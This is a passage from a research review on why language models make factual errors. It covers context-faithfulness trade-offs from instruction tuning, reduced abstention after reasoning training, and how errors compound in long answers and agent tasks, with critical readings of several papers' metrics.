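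Most commitment failures are also weak evidence that the model knew the answer. In about 80% of them, the model wrote a correct first token and then continued wrongly. When the answer was Adam Smith, for example, it wrote "Adam Levine". The probability of "Adam" may have come entirely from the singer's name, and the researchers acknowledge that their threshold can't rule this out. Some other cases may be scoring errors, because a correct answer counts as wrong if it isn't on the list of accepted names.

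The remaining failures, in which even the first token was wrong, roughly doubled in Llama, from 84 to 170, and rose from 81 to 114 in Qwen. In these failures, the wrong token was on average 1.45 times as probable as all the right answer's beginnings combined in the largest Llama instruct model, and 1.65 times as probable in the largest Qwen instruct model. Yeom and colleagues suggest that software could add up the probabilities of different names for the same answer before choosing. That would have fixed the Saint Basil's Cathedral error, but it wouldn't help in these typical cases, where the model gave more probability to a different answer.

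The comparison with base models shows the effect of later training more directly. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen instruct models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In the base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make larger models more decisive, including when they are wrong. A more decisive model doesn't necessarily make more mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch by looking for low confidence.

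Two problems weaken the contrast. The largest Qwen model belongs to the older Qwen2.5 generation, while the smaller ones are Qwen3.5. Base models also often write filler before they answer, so their first token may not be part of the answer. The rise across the Llama instruct models avoids both problems, but it doesn't by itself show that instruction tuning caused the change.

### Instruction tuning and supplied text

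In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, during instruction tuning on three common datasets. They measured reliance on the context with false biographies of real people, passages about invented world events, and Memo Trap, the test that asks for a different ending to a famous saying.

As Llama 2 trained on a dataset called TULU, its reliance on the context rose from about 30% to 60% early on and then fell to about 35%. The other models and training sets showed the same rise and fall. The peak often came well before the model finished its first pass through the training examples. Scores on standard tests kept improving long after reliance had started to drop. One of those tests measures reading comprehension, but its passages agree with what models remember, so a model can do well without relying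 on them.

The researchers first tested whether the model had learned new facts that clashed with the test passages. They removed every training example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5% of one set, but the model still became less willing to accept a passage that gave a false capital. They then kept only the examples that came with a supplied text, about 30% of the set, and the model's reliance on the supplied text still fell. But it hardly fell when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the text.

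In one of their examples, a text says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and in another, a text says the same of Einstein. A model asked which instrument Emmy played has to read the text, but it can answer the question about Einstein from memory. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on questions like Emmy's, and correcting them teaches it to use the text. After that, most of the remaining improvement comes from questions like Einstein's, where relying more on memory also makes the right answer more probable. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model, under assumptions about its data.

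This is good evidence that later training can reduce context-faithfulness without any change in size. The fully tuned Llama 2 model still followed the text slightly more often than the base model, so instruction tuning lost most of an early gain but not all of it. All the models were about the same size, but the explanation suggests how size could matter. A larger model remembers more facts, so more examples in the same training set would resemble the question about Einstein. Larger models might then lose more of the early gain unless developers changed the examples.

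Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that instruction tuning made models worse at using information from the user, in their case when the prompt was formatted as a chat. In the 2024 version of the paper, they reported that few examples in three common training sets depended strongly on supplied text. They explained the decline by saying that models learn from such data to give the user's words less weight.

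### Does improving memory weaken the use of text?

Some methods make a model's answers from memory more accurate without retraining it. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these methods also make a model less faithful to its context. DoLa changes the probabilities of the next token by comparing predictions from different layers of the model, and ICD does so by comparing the model with a version made more prone to hallucinate. ITI and TruthX instead shift the model's internal state in a direction associated with true statements.

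To test faithfulness, the researchers put false facts in the prompt and asked questions that required several steps. In one prompt, Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and the official language of the United States is German. The model must name the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen, so the faithful answer is German. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and FActScore is the share of individual facts in longer answers that a checker could confirm. The last column gives accuracy on the questions with false facts, after ten worked examples.

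| Method | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Following false facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 63.8 | 81.3 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 61.3 | 66.5 |
| ICD | 69.1 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| ITI | 54.7 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 65.3 | 32.7 |

Every method made the model less faithful, and by far the largest drop came from TruthX, which also raised the TruthfulQA score most. The methods also lowered the probability of the answer in the prompt and raised that of the remembered one. This is direct evidence that strengthening a model's answers from memory can weaken its use of context.

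But better recall doesn't fully explain the loss of faithfulness. ITI lowered faithfulness by almost 14 points, yet it barely changed the TruthfulQA score and lowered the FActScore. The methods may have damaged the model more generally, including its ability to reason in several steps or follow the format of the examples. The researchers also count a badly formatted answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, so such damage is hard to separate from reliance on memory.

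The unmodified models also show no trade-off with size on this test. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter one both on TruthfulQA (55.6 against 54.6) and on following false facts (86.1 against 81.3). On ConFiQA, the test with altered passages about popular subjects, the larger model followed the text less often than the smaller one. The ten worked examples may explain the difference, since they made it much clearer that the model should accept the false facts.

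Conversely, training a model to use supplied text can weaken its memory. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One copy learned from instructions with relevant text attached, and the other from instructions alone. On questions whose text contradicted well-known facts, training with text raised accuracy from 60.7% to 72.3% in Llama 3.1 and from 58.2% to 71.0% in Qwen2.5. The copies trained with text did worse than the others when answering without it.

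Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found a similar trade-off in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, each with eight documents attached. Depending on the training run, none, four or all eight documents came from the question's field. Training with more documents from the question's field made the models more accurate when they later had supporting text, but less accurate when they had no text or text that supported a wrong answer. The effect appeared across this range of model sizes.

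Both teams made models rely more on supplied text, but they judged the result by different rules. Lee and colleagues gave credit for following a text that contradicted a known fact, while Uzunoglu and colleagues counted it as an error. The drop in accuracy when no text is supplied is a drawback under either rule.

Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this drawback to what training rewards. If the answer is in the context, a model can reduce its prediction error by copying it, so training does less to make the model store the answer. In their experiments, training with relevant documents shifted parameter updates away from the feed-forward networks, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, and towards attention. They also trained small models of up to 750 million parameters on books, using context windows of different lengths. Scores on multiple-choice questions without supporting text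 peaked with a window of about 2,000 tokens and fell as the window grew to 32,768.

These experiments show that some kinds of training can improve one ability while weakening the other, but not that every improvement does so. In three of the comparisons from FACTS, a company's main model did better than its smaller or cheaper one at answering both from memory and from documents.

### Training for faithfulness at a fixed size

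If later training causes part of the problem, changing that training should help even if the model's size stays the same. The clearest example is *Context-DPO*, in which Bi and colleagues trained models on pairs of faithful and remembered answers. Besides improving Llama 2 and Qwen2, this training raised the share of answers that followed a single altered fact from 39.3% to 78.6% in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and from 35.8% to 69.7% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

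Training on only the faithful answers hardly changed either model, leaving Mistral at 39.4% and Llama 3 at 36.9%. The models apparently needed to learn what to avoid as well as what to write. Bi and colleagues report that their method did no harm on TruthfulQA, so it seems to avoid at least some of the loss in factual accuracy. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also trains on ConFiQA's altered passages, so that models using search results rely less on memory.

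But altered examples don't always teach a model to follow supplied text in general. Goyal and colleagues added passages with substituted names to a set of instruction-tuning examples, increasing its size by 10%. The model became more faithful to false biographies, which resemble the added passages, but did not improve on Memo Trap. Its score on ordinary reading comprehension fell from 76% to 62%, perhaps because it had learned to avoid answers that agreed with its memory. When the additions equalled 1% of a different training set, they helped little and caused no significant harm.

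The researchers also tried updating only the parts of the network that direct attention, to keep the model from memorising more facts during tuning. This helped with invented world events but not with biographies or sayings, and it could lower scores on standard tests.

Training for faithfulness can damage other abilities too. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) describes training Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its instruction-following scores dropped 37.9%. Its answers also became shorter, but that can't explain the whole drop, because scores fell even among answers of similar length.

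One way to limit these drawbacks is to tell the model when to rely on the supplied text. Wang and colleagues added a special marker to training examples whose answers depended on the user's text. Including the marker in later prompts improved performance on such tasks. Lee and colleagues got the best balance from a single model by training it on roughly equal amounts of data with and without supplied text. Two separate models worked better still, with a simple rule that chose between them based on whether the request included a text. The rule doesn't account for whether that text is reliable.

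### Reasoning training and the decision to answer

Concern about reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI published results for o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The system card compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures, assuming that every response that was neither right nor wrong was an abstention.

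| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

Wrong answers doubled between o1 and o3, although o3 also gave more right ones. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge. The table shows that a model can become both more knowledgeable and more likely to guess, but it doesn't compare reasoning training with none, because o1 was also trained to reason.

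Later work tied this willingness more closely to training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should decline, such as those with false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals by more than 80%. Making unanswerable mathematics problems 10% of the training data restored much of the model's ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems.

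The likely reason is that this kind of training usually rewards only a correct final answer, which encourages guessing, as ordinary test scores do. Reasoning models can still abstain often, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. The leading models of late 2026 differ just as widely. Two Gemini 4 models have far lower hallucination rates than Claude Fable 5.2, even though it is more accurate.

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made their models more accurate, which is compatible with the evidence that reasoning training encourages guessing. They compared the same model with thinking on and off, so they didn't measure the effect of the training that taught it to think. They also asked only for a short answer and left abstentions out of the score. A reasoning model could therefore recall more of what it has stored and still guess more often when it hasn't stored the answer.

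## Do errors in long answers compound faster in larger models?

A model has more chance to build on its own mistakes in a long answer than in a short one, because each word it writes joins the context, x_{<i}, for the words that follow. If it confabulates a detail in its second sentence, it may treat that detail as given in the third, just as it would treat a statement in a user's document. It is then being faithful to a context that includes its own mistake. Larger models make fewer initial mistakes, but if they are also better at using context, each mistake could cause more errors later in the answer.

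### How one mistake leads to another

Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked GPT-4 and an earlier version of ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When they asked in a separate conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

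ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any of the work, and then made up evidence to fit. When asked separately about their own false claims, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. But the right reply to most of these follow-up questions was "no", so a tendency to say "no" would raise both figures.

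GPT-4 got only 17% of the original questions right, compared with 40% for ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that size makes snowballing worse, because all 500 questions of each type had the same correct answer, so a bias toward one answer could explain the difference. Telling the models to think step by step before answering cut errors on the prime number questions to 10% or less.

### Error rates at the start and end of an answer

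*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes the strongest claim about size. It tested six sizes of Qwen3, three of Llama 3 and two of OLMo 3, all without written reasoning. The models wrote biographies for FActScore, explained 401 topics for LongFact++, and described 48 subjects that real users had raised with chatbots. Claude split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each one, except for the subjects from real conversations, where it used a fixed collection of web pages. Chakrabarti has not yet checked Claude's labels against human judgement.

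The paper concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their error rates rise more over the course of an answer relative to where they start:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

By this measure, degradation increased up to 39-fold with size, but dividing by the starting error rate exaggerates the difference. The 39-fold figure compares two Qwen3 models on biographies. The 1.7-billion-parameter model started with an error rate of 90.1%, which could rise by at most 11% in relative terms before reaching 100%, and it rose by 5.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model's error rate went from 13.8% to about 45.5%, a relative rise of 230%.

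Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoid this ceiling because they have no upper limit. On that scale the two rises were 0.82 and 1.65, so the second was about twice the first. The table shows the rises on both scales for Qwen3 on LongFact++, with the end rates calculated from the published figures.

| Parameters | Errors at start | Errors at end | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 0.40 |
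| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 0.81 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 1.14 |

The largest model is more accurate throughout. Even at the end of its answers, it makes fewer errors than the 1.7-billion-parameter model makes at the start, so the paper's title is misleading if "reliability" means how often a reader can trust a claim. However, accuracy falls faster in the largest model, by 17 points compared with 9 in the smallest, and the log-odds show that this difference isn't only a ceiling effect. Most of the increase in the drop comes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

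The rise in log-odds also grew with model size in Llama and OLMo on this test. On biographies, it had no steady trend with size. Qwen3's rise was steepest at 4 billion parameters, and OLMo's was much lower in the larger model than in the smaller one (0.32 against 1.17).

### How likely is a second error?

Error rates could rise for reasons other than snowballing, so Chakrabarti also compared neighbouring claims in answers from four Qwen3 models. The table covers answers with at least one true and one false claim, which leaves out topics on which a model got every claim wrong. The last column is calculated from the published probabilities.

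| Parameters | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.4 |

The chance that an error is followed by another falls with model size, from 80% to 50%. The paper emphasises the ratio of this chance to the chance of an error after a true claim, and that ratio rises because its denominator falls even faster. The smallest model could not have matched the largest model's ratio of 1.71. Its chance of an error after a true claim is 74%, so even if every error had been followed by another, its ratio would have been only 1/0.74, or 1.35.

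The odds ratio compares p/(1 − p) in the two cases and has no such limit. It rises between the two smallest models and then hardly changes. When the comparison includes all answers, the ratio stays between about 6 and 7 at every size. These figures give little reason to think that compounding keeps getting stronger as models grow.

They also don't show that the first error causes the second. Neighbouring claims often concern the same part of a subject, and a model that lacks information about where someone studied probably also lacks information about when they graduated.

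### Running out of reliable facts

Models may put their best-known facts first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. When they asked for 100-word biographies, evidence supported 94.5% of the claims, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words.

To test whether early errors cause later ones, researchers put a mistake in the first sentence of an answer, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. Evidence supported 91.2% of the later claims after the false sentence and 90.8% after the original, so the mistake did not lead to more errors.

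The subject matter had a larger effect. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on either a person's early life or their career, evidence supported 86.0% of its claims, compared with 88.3% when it split the 400 words between the two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it knows well. This could also explain part of the steeper decline in larger models, which start with more facts they know well but still have to fill the rest of the answer.

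Mistakes may spread mainly when later claims depend on them. A model that wrongly says a number is not prime needs a false factor to justify its answer, while a wrong birth date has little effect on the rest of a biography. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that mistakes can also spread through repetitive work. Their models translated strings of DNA letters by a fixed rule, so each correct output letter depended only on the input. When the researchers replaced correct earlier letters in the output with wrong ones, the models still became more likely to get the next letter wrong. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, but nearly all of that effect appeared within the first 67 letters.

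### Average disagreement and its spread

Chakrabarti explains snowballing by comparing a model with a stronger one. At each point in an answer, the weaker model gives some possible next tokens a higher probability than the stronger model does, and others a lower one. The average disagreement over the tokens that the weaker model might write is its bias. The disagreement can also vary widely among those tokens, so one draw may be harmless while another starts a claim to which the stronger model assigns a very low probability. Chakrabarti calls this spread, or variance, the model's risk.

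If p_M is the weaker model's probability for a token x and p_O is the stronger one's, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

and its average square splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \text{Var}[\delta]$$

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to each of two possible birth years, while the stronger model assigns them 90% and 10%. The squared bias is 0.26 and the variance is 1.21, so variance makes up 82% of their sum.

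In Qwen3, both the variance and the squared bias shrank as the models grew from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. The squared bias shrank faster, so the variance's share rose from 31% to 49%. The paper presents this rise as a sign that risk worsens with scale, but we would expect it when a model gets closer to the stronger one. If the stronger model in the example gave the two years 55% and 45%, the variance would fall to 0.01, but its share would exceed 99%.

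An experiment provides better evidence that the spread matters. The stronger model ran alongside the weaker one and scored every token. Whenever the weaker model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's first choice, the software intervened for two tokens. It reduced the probability of tokens with unusually high or low disagreement, aiming to halve the variance while keeping the average the same. In six models from the three families, this cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the rate fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. Increasing the variance gave no such benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so the improvement didn't come from just any change to the probabilities.

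The results are based on 20 to 86 answers per model, and the figures are for whichever setting worked best for each model. Since the method needs a stronger model, Chakrabarti describes it as an upper limit on what such control could achieve. Someone who has the stronger model could also just use its answers. The method may also pass on some of the stronger model's knowledge, because the tokens that a weaker model overrates most are often false.

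When the software intervened only between two consecutive false claims, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. These cases were chosen because the second claim was false, so any change could only help. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the method prevented 33% to 39%, although about half of all claims after an error were true without it. Generating the second claim again without reducing the variance would show whether the reduction prevents more errors than a simple retry.

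### Follow-on errors and uncertainty scores

A common way to detect confabulation is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this by grouping the answers by meaning and calculating

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread across groups.

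Chakrabarti adapted the method to individual claims by sorting 25 answers to the same prompt by whether they supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. In four Qwen3 models, false claims that followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the first false claim in a run, so a detector that flags high entropy would tend to miss them. These follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common as first errors (10,900 versus 2,858).

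The adaptation may cause part of this. If one answer contains an invented detail and the other 24 don't mention it, the score is only 0.17, which is also the average for follow-on errors in the 8-billion-parameter model. Asking the model directly about that detail might reveal much more disagreement. The comparison also covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how well the score separates them from true ones.

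The paper argues that such detectors are inherently unable to detect the problem, because the variance depends on the stronger model's probabilities, which the weaker model's output doesn't contain. A detector can't calculate the variance from that output, but it can find false claims without doing so. For example, GPT-5 avoided many errors on short questions by comparing two of its own answers. Probes that read a model's internal state also have access to more information than its output probabilities provide.

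Amit and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different method. Within a single long answer, the probabilities many models assigned to their own words barely separated right items from wrong ones (AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7). Reasoning made the answers more accurate but lowered AUROC by 23% on average.

### Making large models write less

If errors compound in long answers, shorter answers should help. Hakim (2026) evaluated 31 models on 1,485 problems in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion.

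Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small models and four large ones, with and without a limit on answer length (50 words for mathematics, for example). The limit raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3, which cut the small models' lead from 44 points to 15. The large models moved ahead on two of the five tests, going from a 13-point deficit to an 8-point lead in school mathematics and from a 27-point deficit to a 16-point lead in science. On BoolQ, which requires reading a passage, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

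The choice of problems favours this result. Large models had done badly on all of them and small models well, so almost any change of prompt would be likely to narrow the gap. The two reversals also come from only 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. The experiment doesn't show how a length limit would affect results on the 715 original problems where large models did better than small ones.

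### Mistakes in long tasks

Compounding matters most for agents, which take many steps in a row, each adding to the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They counted a turn as right if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

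The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a clean history but still got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scaling alone doesn't fix the problem. But Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Removing old turns from the context also helped non-thinking models.

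Larger models nevertheless completed more turns before their first mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of no error is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in per-step accuracy can therefore outweigh greater sensitivity to past errors.

The researchers also reviewed records of failed runs on three more realistic agent tests. By their estimate, agents repeated or built on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures on research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

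Putting the correct information back into the context can stop an error from persisting. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B numbered the entries in a ledger and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval secretly added 10 to one of its earlier numbers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the true count before each new entry, it returned to the right number within two steps.

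The timing of checks matters too. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes four-stage chains in which each model passes its text to the next. GPT-4o's ability to detect false claims fell by 21 points along the chain, as bare figures became part of polished conclusions. Checks between the stages, using the same tools as a check at the end, cut the share of surviving false claims by 42 points.

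### Correcting a mistake partway through

A model can stop an error from compounding if it notices the error while still writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models without reasoning training by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 was 3, one model corrected it at length. When the same words appeared as its own, it simply stopped. Tsui measured the difference as

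$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{own error})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{user's error})}$$

The average was 64.5%, with no clear improvement in larger models. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average by 89%, so the models could often correct the mistake but didn't start to without it.

Planted mistakes may be easier to fix than real ones. Tsui showed models errors that they had made naturally and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4% to 11% of these errors, even when the errors appeared to come from a user. For many real mistakes, noticing the error isn't enough to fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even after the researchers had located the error.

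Larger models seem to recover better from planted errors in mathematical reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), such errors lowered success by an average of 78% in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42% in larger ones. But in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), larger reasoning models were worse at recovering from short, irrelevant planted thoughts, even though they were better at identifying them as unhelpful.

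A model can also recover from an error without visibly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models from the R1 family reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while a planted error remained uncorrected in their written reasoning. Someone checking only the reasoning would wrongly expect those answers to be false.

Later training probably explains much of the difference between models. Tsui found that typical examples in ordinary instruction data contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while two large reasoning datasets contain dozens per example. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. However, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models given similar training learned to reliably fix planted errors but not their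 own.
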